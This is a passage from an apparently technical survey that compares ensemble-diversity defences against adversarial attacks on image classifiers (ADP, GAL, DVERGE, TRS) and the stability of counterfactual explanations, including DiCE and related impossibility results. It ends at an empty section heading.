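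Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles of five members to differ and tested them only against transfer attacks. On CIFAR10, this training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. It raised accuracy against the most damaging of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0% at an attack strength of 0.03, but only from 3.2% to 11.7% at 0.09.

### DVERGE: different fragile features

Image classifiers often rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can overwrite. Separately trained networks tend to pick up the same fragile patterns, which may be why attacks transfer so easily between them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained each member to avoid the fragile features that the others rely on. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who certified smoothed ensembles.)

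Their method starts from a training image x_s with label y_s and an unrelated image x. For each member j, it constructs a disguised image,

x′_j = the z closest to x in member j's internal signals, with z no further than ε from x_s.

If x_s shows a ship and x shows a dog, x′_j still looks like a ship to a person, but member j tends to call it a dog. Every other member i then trains to call it a ship, by minimising

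Σ −log p_i(y_s | x′_j), summed over all members j other than i.

Training updates the members in turn, so each keeps adapting to the others' current weaknesses. Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding members directly for failing to detect the dog. That reward has no upper limit, so training might never converge, and they instead trained the members to give the right answer.

In ordinary adversarial training, a model learns from images altered to fool it, which forces it to stop relying on fragile features. A DVERGE member learns only from images altered to fool the other members. It can classify these images correctly by relying on different fragile features, which keeps its accuracy on unaltered images high.

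On CIFAR10, with three members and a strength of 0.03, only 3–6% of the altered images that fooled one member also fooled another. The figure was 60–70% for ADP, and it exceeded 80% between two of the three GAL members. Accuracy on unaltered images was 91.3%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. Under transfer attack, an image counted as correct only if the ensemble withstood all 30 altered versions of it. Robust accuracy by this measure was 51.0%, compared with 0% for the ordinary ensemble.

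An attacker who knows about the defence can attack more effectively, even without seeing the ensemble. When the substitute models were also trained with DVERGE, robust accuracy fell to 23.8% for the three-member ensemble and from 65.0% to 32.0% for the eight-member one.

### TRS: different directions and smoother members

*TRS* (2021) explains why different gradient directions aren't enough by themselves to stop attacks from transferring. A gradient describes a model only very close to one image. A short distance away, the model's loss may rise in other directions.

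Take two members whose margins, after a change of u to one feature and v to another, are

1 − u − k × v² and 1 − v − k × u².

Their gradients at the starting point are at right angles for any k. If k is 0, both margins are linear, and the shortest change that flips both members has an L2 length of 1.41. If k is 10, raising both features by 0.27 is enough, a change of length 0.38. Because the gradients at the starting point are the same in both cases, a training method that uses only those gradients can't distinguish the two pairs.

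The same paper proves an upper limit on transfer. Let β be the fastest rate at which a loss gradient can change per unit of L2 distance, so that a small β means a smooth model. Let S be the largest cosine between the two members' gradients, B the greatest length of any gradient, and ε the L2 length of the change. The probability that a change makes both members give the same wrong class, chosen by the attacker, is at most

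(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − ε × B × (1 + √((1 + S) / 2)) − β × ε²),

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the members' average losses on unaltered images and ℓ is the lowest loss that either gives to the attacker's chosen class on those images. The formula applies only if the denominator is positive.

With ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 4 and B = ε = 1, the limits are:

| β | Gradients at right angles (S = 0) | Gradients in the same direction (S = 1) |
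|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 34% | no limit |

The middle term of the denominator stays between ε × B and 2ε × B, whatever the gradients' directions. The curvature term has no upper limit, so the guarantee disappears for sharply curved members regardless of those directions. In this bound, smoothness helps mainly by making each member hard to fool, and the angle between the members' gradients matters less.

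The method that follows from this, transferability reduced smooth training (TRS), adds two penalties for each pair of members:

λ₁ × |cos(g_a, g_b)| + λ₂ × max(|g_a| + |g_b|).

The maximum is taken over all images within a set distance of the training image, because penalising the gradient's length only at that image would leave the area around it uneven. Using the absolute value of the cosine makes right angles between gradients the goal. Under GAL, two members do best if their gradients are exactly opposite, but *TRS* argues that such members contradict rather than complement each other.

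Results with each penalty removed in turn support the theory. On CIFAR10, at an attack strength of 0.02, three members trained only for different gradient directions had a white-box robust accuracy of 0.0%, compared with 13.8% for members trained only for smoothness and 15.1% for members trained for both. On MNIST, at a strength of 0.15, the figures were 0.0%, 80.7% and 85.1%. Diversity therefore improved robust accuracy slightly, and only when the members were also trained for smoothness.

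### What happened when others repeated the tests

*TRS* ran all four methods through the same attacks on CIFAR10. The white-box attack took 50 steps and started from five random points.

| Method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Transfer attack, 0.03 | White-box attack, 0.01 | White-box attack, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 91.6% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.1% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 49.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
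| TRS | 86.7% | 65.8% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% for ADP at a white-box strength of 0.01 and 30.4% at 0.02. Yang and colleagues also re-ran it and got 9.3% and 0.4%, close to the figures in the table. The main difference seems to be the length of the attack's search for a harmful change, which Pang and colleagues stopped after ten steps.

The re-tests then extended the search further, at a strength of 0.01:

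| Steps | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 37.1% | 50.5% |
| 500 | 3.5% | 7.8% | 35.8% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 7.8% | 35.7% | 50.2% |

ADP lost two thirds of what remained, while DVERGE and TRS barely changed. *TRS* credits a 2020 study of adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues with the earlier finding that ADP ensembles fail once an attack runs until it stops improving. Yang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the older diversity measures leave an ensemble far from robust.

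The number of steps doesn't explain every discrepancy. Another attack, which penalises large changes instead of forbidding them, ran for 1,000 steps in both papers. At what appears to be the same setting on MNIST, Pang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 89.5% for ADP, while *TRS* reported 0.0%. The TRS ensemble reached only 1.4%, so its resistance to attacks with a strict per-pixel limit didn't extend to this kind of attack.

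#### Signs that an attack was too weak

An attacker who knows the parameters can do anything that one without them can, so a white-box attack should never do less damage than a transfer attack. With eight ADP members and a strength of 0.02, Yang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 4.9% under white-box attack and only 0.4% under transfer attack. They took this as a sign that ADP hides the gradients that the white-box attack follows, without removing the harmful changes. Anyone reading such a paper can make this comparison without special knowledge of the defence.

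Testing with a weak attack can also rank defences in the wrong order. Under a one-step attack of strength 0.04, the ensemble trained only for different gradient directions classified 35.0% of images correctly, compared with 24.9% for the full TRS ensemble. Under the 50-step attack at strength 0.01, the gradient-direction ensemble got every image wrong, while the full TRS ensemble got half of them right. A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image, so a defence that distorts the gradient there is more likely to block it.

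The figures for DVERGE and TRS held up under longer attacks, and TRS also did about as well against two attacks that adjust their own step size. But these were general-purpose attacks, and an adaptive attack might lower the figures again.

### Measuring how much members differ

All four methods came with a new measure of diversity, although statisticians already had several. The older ones count errors. For two members, sort the test inputs into four shares: a, where both are right; b, where only the first is right; c, where only the second is right; and d, where both are wrong. Then

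- disagreement = b + c (for members that give different answers whenever exactly one is right);
- double fault = d;
- correlation of errors = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d)).

High disagreement, few double faults and a low correlation all suggest that the members' mistakes fall in different places. None of these figures determines how often a vote of three or more members is right. Suppose each of three members is wrong on 30% of inputs and each pair is wrong together on 10%. Every pair then has a disagreement of 40%, a double-fault rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.05. If t is the share of inputs on which all three are wrong, the majority is wrong on

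3 × 10% − 2 × t.

If the shared mistakes of all three pairs fall on the same inputs, t is 10% and the vote is wrong on 10% of inputs. If the three members are never all wrong at once, t is 0 and the vote is wrong on 30%, no better than a single member. The statistics for each pair are the same in both cases. The vote does better when all three members fail together because two mistakes on an input already make it wrong, and a third adds no further error.

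Kuncheva and Whitaker thoroughly compared such measures in 2003. According to Yang and colleagues, they found that more diverse ensembles are generally more accurate, but that a stronger link would require specially designed measures and training methods. Pang and colleagues cite the same work when they say that ensemble diversity has no strict definition. They also argue against using error counts in training, because modern networks make few errors on their training data, so making those errors more diverse mostly means making the networks less accurate.

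#### Errors under attack

The same statistics mean something different when an attacker alters each image separately for each member. Suppose each of two members fails on 95% of the images altered for it. Matching the results by original image then gives a double-fault rate of at least 90%, even if no single altered image fools both members. The double faults show that both members are weak, but not whether they share a weakness.

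A transfer rate fixes part of this, because it measures how often an altered image made to fool one member also fools another. But it doesn't cover the attack that matters for an ensemble, which targets the averaged prediction directly.

### Low transfer between members is not enough

DVERGE nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between its three members, but the ensemble still failed under white-box attack. Its robust accuracy was 37.4% at an attack strength of 0.01, 10.2% at 0.02 and 2.2% at 0.03. Ordinary training gave only 1.1% at 0.01, so the members' differences did help, but only against very small changes. Increasing the ensemble to eight members raised accuracy to 56.5% at 0.01 and 10.7% at 0.03.

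Yang and colleagues expected something like this, because their method makes the members' weaknesses differ but doesn't remove them. Even when three equally robust linear members have gradients at right angles, the shortest change that flips all three is only √3 (about 1.73) times as long as the shortest change that flips one.

Their other experiments show that less transfer doesn't always go with more robustness. DVERGE can compare the members' internal signals at any layer of the network. Yang and colleagues found that using deep layers reduced transfer between members, whereas shallow layers made each member more robust in its own right. The shallow layers gave the better ensembles:

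| Layer used in training | Transfer attack, 0.03 | White-box attack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| Thirteenth | 50.2% | 36.5% |
| Nineteenth | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| Twentieth (output) | 37.3% | 33.5% |
| Random layer in each round | 51.0% | 37.4% |

A second experiment varied how far the disguised training images could depart from the originals. For five members, increasing that distance from 0.05 to 0.07 raised robust accuracy under transfer attack from 57.2% to 66.5% but lowered white-box robust accuracy from 48.9% to 42.3%. Judging the two ensembles by transfer attacks alone would therefore favor the one that is less robust to white-box attacks. At the larger distance, one pair of members had come to share many weaknesses, with 79% of the altered images that fooled one also fooling the other. Yang and colleagues suspect that this explains the drop in white-box accuracy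 but did not establish it.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker can find out. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that many deployed systems keep their parameters secret, and a defence against transfer attacks has some value for these systems. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that information about a hidden model can leak, so an owner who uses DVERGE still relies on the model staying secret.

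### Members already trained to resist attack

Adversarial training is much more effective than any of these methods used alone. An ensemble of three members that Yang and colleagues trained this way had a white-box robust accuracy of 59.2% at a strength of 0.02, compared with 15.1% for TRS, the best of the four methods. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 77.2% compared with 86.7% for TRS. The two robust accuracies come from different papers, but both papers used 50-step attacks with five random starts, and their results for DVERGE differ by at most half a percentage point.

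Going from three to eight members raised the robust accuracy of such ensembles at 0.03 only slightly, from 48.2% to 48.9%. The members learned to resist the same attacks on the same data, so they may well share most of their remaining weaknesses. A method that makes them differ could therefore help, in principle.

Three of the four groups combined their method with adversarial training and tested the result under white-box attack on CIFAR10:

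| Method added | Attack strength | Adversarial training alone | With the method added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 0.02 | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE, five members | 0.01 | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| DVERGE, five members | 0.03 | 48.5% | 42.2% |
| TRS, three members | 0.01 | 88.4% | 90.7% |
| TRS, three members | 0.02 | 76.1% | 76.6% |

(The TRS rows leave out images that the ensemble gets wrong even without an attack, so they run higher than the others.)

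The ADP result is the least informative. Pang and colleagues measured it in the same series of tests as other ADP figures that fell sharply under longer attacks. Their adversarial training was also weak. Yang and colleagues' version reached about 59% against a longer attack of the same strength.

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised robust accuracy against small changes and lowered it against larger ones. The gain against small changes doesn't mean that individual decisions became harder to flip, because accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 78.6% to 83.4%. Of the images the ensemble classified correctly without an attack, it still classified about 88% correctly at an attack strength of 0.01, compared with 89% under adversarial training alone. At 0.03, that share was 51%, compared with 62% under adversarial training alone.

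Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in robustness to the networks' limited capacity: a network that learns varied fragile features has less room for features that withstand attack. The DVERGE loss also has more influence in larger ensembles, because each member's loss is a sum over all the other members. With eight members, accuracy on unaltered images was 85.0% and robust accuracy at 0.03 was 40.8%, eight points below adversarial training alone. Halving the weight of the DVERGE loss moved both figures back towards those of adversarial training. The two approaches also computed their training attacks differently, one against the whole ensemble and the other against each member, so diversity may not explain the whole difference.

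The combination looks better against transfer attacks. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests, members that had trained on attacks against a separate, fixed model scored 65.9% against the most damaging attack of strength 0.03. Adding GAL raised the score to 71.3% at that strength and from 30.5% to 46.3% at 0.09. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.9% to 84.7%. DVERGE produced a smaller improvement, from 73.8% to 76.6% with five members at 0.03, and slightly lowered the score at 0.07.

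TRS is the only method in the table that made already correct decisions harder to flip under a 50-step white-box attack. On CIFAR10, the improvement was smaller at attack strength 0.02 than at 0.01, and under a one-step attack of strength 0.04 the combination did slightly worse, at 58.0% against 60.0%. *TRS* nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent and largest for strong attacks.

The description fits MNIST better. Both ensembles were trained on changes of up to 0.2. Under a transfer attack of strength 0.4, the ensemble with adversarial training alone kept 8.1% of its correct answers, while the one that combined it with TRS kept 98.5%. But TRS makes an ensemble's members smoother as well as more varied, and in the tests without adversarial training, smoothness accounted for nearly all of the gain.

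## Proofs and tests of reporting several counterfactuals

Reporting several counterfactuals can't make a decision harder to flip, but it may make explanations more stable, meaning that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical counterfactuals. Whether counterfactuals still work after the model is retrained is a separate question.

### Why one counterfactual cannot always be stable

Leofante and Potyka demonstrate the problem with a ball. Suppose a monitoring system treats a machine's readings as normal if they lie less than 10 units from a target, in L2 distance, and raises an alarm otherwise. The nearest counterfactual to a normal reading lies straight outwards from the target. Two readings on opposite sides of the target, each 0.01 away from it, are 0.02 apart, but their nearest counterfactuals are 20 apart. Moving both readings closer to the target shrinks the gap between them, while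 their counterfactuals stay 20 apart, so no value of k makes this explainer (ε, k)-robust.

In this example, the closer the reading is to the target, the harder the decision is to flip and the less stable its explanation is. At a distance s from the target, the decision robustness is 10 − s, and moving the reading slightly sideways moves its nearest counterfactual 10 / s times as far.

| Distance from the target | Decision robustness | Movement of the counterfactual, per unit of sideways movement |
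|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 100 |

Decision robustness is highest at the target, where it equals 10 and every point on the edge of the ball is a nearest counterfactual. So a large counterfactual distance is not evidence that the explanation is stable.

The problem does not occur for readings outside the ball, because the nearest normal reading is always unique, and when the reading being explained changes, the nearest normal reading moves no further than it does. The same is true whenever the region a person wants to reach is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, a bank that requires both a minimum income and minimum savings has a convex region of approved applicants.

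Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least €40,000 or savings of at least €30,000. An applicant with an income of €30,010 and savings of €20,000 is told that she should earn €9,990 more. Her neighbour, with an income of €30,000 and savings of €20,010, is told that he should save €9,990 more. The applicants are €14 apart, but their counterfactuals are about €14,100 apart. This kind of rule gives approved applicants two separate reasons, which makes their approval harder to overturn, but it also makes single explanations to rejected applicants less stable.

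### A general impossibility theorem

An explainer might avoid the jump by sometimes reporting a counterfactual other than the nearest. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this can't work for every classifier. They treat an explanation as an arrow from the person's present features and require only that it point towards some change that is within reach and good enough. The arrow can have any nonzero length, and if several directions meet the requirement, it can point in any of them. Even so, for any limit on how far people can move, there is a continuous scoring function for which no such explainer varies continuously with the input.

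A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a person at position x has a score of x², wants to raise it by at least 1, and can move by at most 2. Moving right by 2 adds 4x + 4 to the score, which is enough if x is at least −0.75. Moving left by 2 adds 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.75. The arrow therefore has to point left below −0.75 and right above 0.75. If it changes continuously, it must have length zero somewhere in between. A person at that point can reach the goal by moving 2 in either direction, but an arrow of length zero gives them no direction to move.

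Fokkema and colleagues give an example inspired by van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card. A website rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. If the person is slightly lighter than the background, the shortest way to increase the contrast is to lighten the person and darken the background, and if the person is slightly darker, it is the reverse. On one rejected picture, popular methods that score the importance of each pixel, including LIME and SHAP, gave every pixel about the same score. Following those scores would mean brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly, which would not increase the contrast, so none of the methods gave usable advice.

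The theorem concerns what can happen for some classifiers. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that nearest counterfactuals vary continuously when the target region is convex. They expect few practical models to meet this condition, since adding one squared feature to a linear model can break it. In the basic two-class case, the points with exactly tied nearest counterfactuals fill no volume, but everyone near such a point has a close neighbour with a very different explanation. If they had to choose, they would keep usable advice over stability. They also tentatively suggest reporting a set of options instead of one.

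### Instability that comes from the search

Ties are a property of the classifier, so even a perfect search can't remove them. An imperfect search adds more instability. Many explainers start at the person's input and improve a candidate step by step until no small step helps. Two nearby starting points can then lead to different stopping points, one much further from its starting point than the other.

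Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a model's owner can exploit this. They trained neural networks together with a small adjustment to the input, so that once the adjustment is added, the explainer finds much smaller changes that would lead to a favourable decision. An auditor who runs the explainer on ordinary records finds that men and women need changes of similar size, while the owner can secretly add the adjustment for men. In one example, altering a man's age by half a year was enough.

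They tested four explainers on data about loans and violent crime. On the crime data, the average size of the changes that Wachter and colleagues' method found for the favoured group fell from 35.31 to 1.76, a factor of 20.1. For DiCE, a widely used program that generates several counterfactuals at once, the average fell by a factor of 4.5 on the crime data and 2.0 on the loan data. The manipulated DiCE models were about as accurate as the unmodified ones.

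Slack and colleagues measured both distances from the original input, so the closer counterfactual was available to the original person. The explainer missed it and reported one that was, on average, twenty times as far away. An exact search would have prevented this particular failure.

DiCE's factors show that generating several counterfactuals is not enough to make an explanation stable. Slack and colleagues generated four counterfactuals and kept only the closest, so the factors don't show what happens when a person sees all four. The remedies they tried did not involve diversity. Starting the search from a randomly altered copy of the input cut the factor of 20.1 to 1.2, but the manipulated model's accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 75.3%. Limiting which features the search could change also helped, with little effect on accuracy.

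### Returning every counterfactual that is nearly the nearest

Leofante and Potyka describe a theoretical explainer that returns every ε-approximate counterfactual, meaning every counterfactual at most ε further from the input than the nearest one. They prove that if two inputs get the same decision and are less than ε/2 apart, the set returned for each contains all the nearest counterfactuals of the other.

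The proof needs a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let c be a nearest counterfactual for x₁. Going from x₂ to c by way of x₁ gives

d(x₂, c) ≤ d(x₂, x₁) + d(x₁, c) < ε/2 + cfd(x₁).

Since the two inputs get the same decision, any counterfactual for x₂ is also one for x₁. Therefore

cfd(x₁) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + cfd(x₂) < ε/2 + cfd(x₂).

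Together these give d(x₂, c) < cfd(x₂) + ε, so c is in the set for x₂.

For the two loan applicants, a tolerance of €1,000 is ample. Both now hear about the income route and the savings route. In the ball, every reading within ε/2 of the target gets a set that includes the whole edge, so the jump from one side to the other no longer occurs. (The conditions on the distance are not trivial. A measure of effort can fail the symmetry condition, because earning €5,000 more is harder than earning €5,000 less.)

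The guarantee covers only the nearest counterfactuals. A counterfactual that is further away, but inside the tolerance by δ, is still reported if the input moves by less than δ/2. For example, with a tolerance of €1,000, a counterfactual €400 further away than the nearest is inside the tolerance by €600, so it is still reported if the input moves by less than €300. A counterfactual exactly at the limit can drop out after an arbitrarily small movement.

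The complete set can therefore still change abruptly. Suppose an applicant has an income of 31 and savings of 20, which leaves her 9 short on income and 10 short on savings. With a tolerance of 1, her set contains many counterfactuals with a higher income and exactly one, at the limit, that changes only her savings. If her income rises by one euro, the savings-only counterfactual drops out. It was more than 10 away from all the others, so the distance between her old and new sets, as measured in the definition of (ε, k)-robustness, is more than 5. Leofante and Potyka acknowledge that the complete set is not (ε, k)-robust in general. It protects the best advice because the instability affects the most distant options instead.

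A larger problem is that there can be too many counterfactuals to list. With continuous features, the number of ε-approximate counterfactuals is infinite, and with discrete features it can grow exponentially with the number of features. Most are also near-copies of one another. Diversity is a way to choose a few that represent the rest.

### Measuring the diversity of a set

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE to give people several different ways to change a decision. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) writes out what DiCE minimises when it looks for n counterfactuals c₁, …, cₙ to an input x:

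(1/n) × Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/n) × Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₙ).

The first two terms penalise a wrong decision and distance from x, as in the minimisation of Wachter and colleagues, and the last rewards diversity, measured as the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025), a later explainer that adopts the same term, defines the similarity of two counterfactuals as 1 / (1 + their distance). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are 1 apart and 0.99 if they are 9 apart, so moving them further apart adds little to the reward.

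Leofante and Potyka evaluate diversity as the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals, which can rank sets differently from the determinant. Suppose two of three counterfactuals are identical and the third is 9 away from them. The average distance is 6, but the duplicate makes the determinant 0. If all three are instead 4 apart, the average falls to 4 but the determinant rises to 0.90. Their algorithm uses a third measure, the angle between two counterfactuals as seen from the input, so two counterfactuals in the same direction count as similar however far apart they are.

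None of these measures involves a second input, so none of them measures stability. But diversity can limit how much the advice changes between neighbouring inputs. In a two-dimensional version of the ball, suppose the explainer reports the nearest counterfactual along with others spaced evenly around the circle. The largest possible distance between the sets for two neighbouring readings is 20 with one counterfactual, 14.1 with two, 6.2 with five and 3.1 with ten. The two readings can still be arbitrarily close, so the explainer is never (ε, k)-robust.

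This works less well when there are many features. With 100 features, an explainer could report 200 counterfactuals, one raising and one lowering each feature, and some points on the edge would still be 13.4 away from the closest counterfactual.

### An algorithm that reports five

Leofante and Potyka's practical algorithm looks for candidates among the training examples.

1. It sorts the examples that get a different decision by their distance from the input.
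2. It keeps the closest ones, either a fixed number or all those within a chosen percentage of the smallest distance.
3. It goes through these in order, starting with the closest, and keeps each one that differs enough from those it has already kept. In the main tests, the cosine distance had to be at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60°.
4. From each remaining example, it runs a binary search along the straight line towards the input. It repeatedly tests the midpoint and stops when it has located a change of decision to within 0.1.

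The theorem doesn't apply to this algorithm because the proof relies on returning every ε-approximate counterfactual. A small movement can change which example is closest. The filter then starts from a different example and may reject ones it would otherwise have kept.

The algorithm also has a source of stability unrelated to diversity. It takes candidates for neighbouring inputs from the same fixed list of examples, in nearly the same order, and makes no random choices. An explainer that searches the whole space afresh for each input lacks this source of stability.

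### The comparison with DiCE

Leofante and Potyka compared their algorithm with DiCE on five datasets, covering diabetes, nitrogen dioxide levels, credit risk, spam and the popularity of online news. They trained a small neural network on each. For every test input, they used a normal distribution centred on that input to draw a slightly different one that received the same decision. They then ran each algorithm on both inputs and measured the distance between the two sets of counterfactuals. They limited each set to five counterfactuals to keep it readable.

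The table below uses L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all features, after scaling each feature to a common range. The shift is the average set distance, which takes the mean rather than the maximum of the distances from each counterfactual to the closest one in the other set. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Dataset and explainer | Shift between the two sets | Average distance within a set | Average distance from the input |
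|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Leofante and Potyka | 0.21 ± 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| Diabetes, DiCE | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
| News, Leofante and Potyka | 0.88 ± 0.78 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| News, DiCE | 1.73 ± 0.72 | 1.91 | 3.59 |
| Spam, Leofante and Potyka | 0.50 ± 0.23 | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Spam, DiCE | 4.20 ± 1.52 | 8.02 | 7.26 |

The new algorithm's sets shifted less on average in all three cases. The algorithm was also much faster, taking 0.02 seconds per run on the diabetes data compared with 73 seconds for DiCE. On the spam data, only 89% of DiCE's results were valid.

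On the diabetes data, however, the standard deviation of the new algorithm's shift is about as large as the shift itself, so the algorithm won't be steadier than DiCE for every person. The precision of the averages is also hard to judge, because the paper gives 20 test inputs per dataset in its text but 50 in its table captions. With 20 independent inputs, the diabetes gap of 0.12 would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The corresponding gap in the maximum set distance, 0.51 against 0.66, would be only 1.3 standard errors.

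The test also doesn't match the definition it is meant to support, because (ε, k)-robustness concerns the worst pair of neighbouring inputs, and a random perturbation of a random test input will seldom cross a tie. The paper doesn't give the size of the perturbations, so readers can't convert the shifts into an estimate of k.

### Did diversity produce the gain?

Leofante and Potyka's algorithm and DiCE are both designed to return diverse counterfactuals, but they differ in many other ways. The algorithm starts from training examples, while DiCE uses a gradient-based search. Leofante and Potyka also tuned their own settings on separate inputs but ran DiCE with its defaults. The gain is still real for someone choosing between the two programs, but these differences make its cause hard to identify.

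The spam results are evidence against diversity as the explanation for stability. DiCE's counterfactuals were thirteen times as far apart as the new algorithm's, yet its sets shifted more than eight times as much. On the news data, however, the more diverse sets were more stable.

Closeness to the input may explain more. Counterfactuals that lie close to the input have less room to move apart, and the new algorithm's were closer on every dataset. As a rough check, dividing the shift by the average distance from the input gives 19% for the new algorithm and 18% for DiCE on the diabetes data, so the new algorithm's advantage disappears there. It keeps an advantage on the news data (33% against 48%) and the spam data (45% against 58%). On the 50 inputs that Leofante and Potyka used for tuning, which should, if anything, favour their algorithm, DiCE had the smaller ratio on four of the five datasets.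 A person who has to follow the advice may well care more about the absolute shift, but proximity alone can make that shift smaller.

Comparing variants of the same algorithm is more informative, because fewer things change. Leofante and Potyka also ran it without the binary search, so that it reported the training examples themselves. This spread the sets out. It also slightly increased the maximum set distance on all three datasets in the main comparison:

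| Dataset | Average distance within a set, with and without the binary search | Maximum set distance, with and without the binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.39, 1.71 | 0.51, 0.63 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.78, 1.11 | 0.33, 0.39 |
| News | 3.45, 4.35 | 1.94, 2.14 |

Leofante and Potyka write that the average set distance rose as well, but on the news data it fell from 0.88 to 0.79. One possible reason is that two neighbouring inputs often select the same training examples, so without the binary search the shift is zero. When they select different ones, the examples lie further apart than the points the search would have found.

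The choice of filter also affects how diverse and stable the sets are. In the tuning results under L1, selecting by distance instead of angle reduced diversity on four of the five datasets and reduced the shift on all five. On the credit data, the average distance within a set fell from 0.96 to 0.53, and the shift fell from 0.35 to 0.10. Under L2, selecting by distance left diversity about the same and made the sets slightly less stable on at least four datasets. A stricter filter may also return fewer counterfactuals, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of diversity.

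The cleanest test would be to switch the filter off and report the five closest candidates, however similar. Leofante and Potyka included a threshold of zero in their tuning and report that 0.5 gave the best results overall. That is some evidence for filtering, but "overall" covers several measures, including diversity, which a diversity filter can be expected to improve.

### Later explainers, ensembles of explainers and axioms

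Later work still treats diversity as a goal in its own right. Sanderson and colleagues evaluate GradCFA on validity, closeness, the number of changed features, realism and diversity, but not stability. Their search starts from random values and adds random noise when it gets stuck. The randomness helps it find better counterfactuals, but two runs for the same person can produce different advice unless the program reuses the same random numbers.

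Diversity can also come from combining explainers. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes that even very similar methods produce counterfactuals that differ considerably. He and his collaborators therefore run several good methods, pool the results, and discard every counterfactual that is worse than another on some criterion and better on none. If few remain, the person can look at them all. Otherwise, the program picks the one closest to an ideal point, which combines the best value achieved on each criterion.

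Stefanowski reports that the approach was useful in experiments on several datasets. But picking one counterfactual at the end brings back the problem of ties. Suppose lower scores are better, and one counterfactual scores 0.2 on distance and 0.6 on realism, while another scores 0.6 on distance and 0.2 on realism. The ideal point is (0.2, 0.2), and both lie 0.4 away from it. A tiny change in the person's features can then decide which one she is shown, however many explainers contributed to the pool.

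In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) set out nine formal requirements for explainers and prove which of them can be satisfied together. One requirement, Equivalence, is an extreme form of stability in which all inputs with the same decision get the same explanations. They prove that no explainer can always satisfy Equivalence while also giving every person at least one non-empty explanation made up only of feature values the person doesn't already have.

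The earlier fraud example shows why. In it, an order is fraudulent exactly when its billing and delivery countries differ. One fraudulent order has billing country A and delivery country B, and the other has the reverse. Together they contain every possible value of each feature, so any value in a shared explanation already appears in at least one of the orders.

Equivalence becomes possible if explanations may repeat values the person already has. An explainer can then list every combination of values that rules out the present decision, whatever the other features are. Both fraudulent orders would get the same two explanations, "both countries are A" and "both countries are B". The list is perfectly stable because it contains all the options, but it quickly gets long. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a classifier that recommends outings has only two features and nine possible inputs, yet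 every day on which it recommends the beach gets the same eight explanations.

Amgoud and Cooper mention diversity and stability as separate properties that can help choose among the explainers their axioms allow. They do not prove a connection between the two, and leave the robustness of the new types of counterfactual they identify to future research.

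## Tests of counterfactuals across retrained and competing models

A stable explainer gives similar applicants similar advice, but that advice is based on a single model. Banks retrain their models and often have several equally accurate ones to choose from. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) describes an applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another that is just as accurate. Variety among good models therefore creates a problem for explanations before it can help them.

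### Two accurate rules and one applicant

In the earlier bank example, every customer has savings equal to half their yearly income. One of the bank's rules approves incomes of at least 36,000 euros and the other approves savings of at least 18,000 euros, so the two rules always agree about these customers. Both reject an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has saved 15,000.

| Counterfactual | Income | Savings | L2 distance | Income rule | Savings rule |
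|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest for the income rule | 36 | 15 | 6 | approves | rejects |
| Nearest for the savings rule | 30 | 18 | 3 | rejects | approves |
| Nearest for both rules | 36 | 18 | 6.71 | approves | approves |

The counterfactual that satisfies both rules is further away than the other two, but it is the only one that looks like a real customer of this bank. Models trained on the same data tend to agree where they have training data and differ elsewhere, which suggests looking for counterfactuals among the data.

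### Counterfactuals in dense regions

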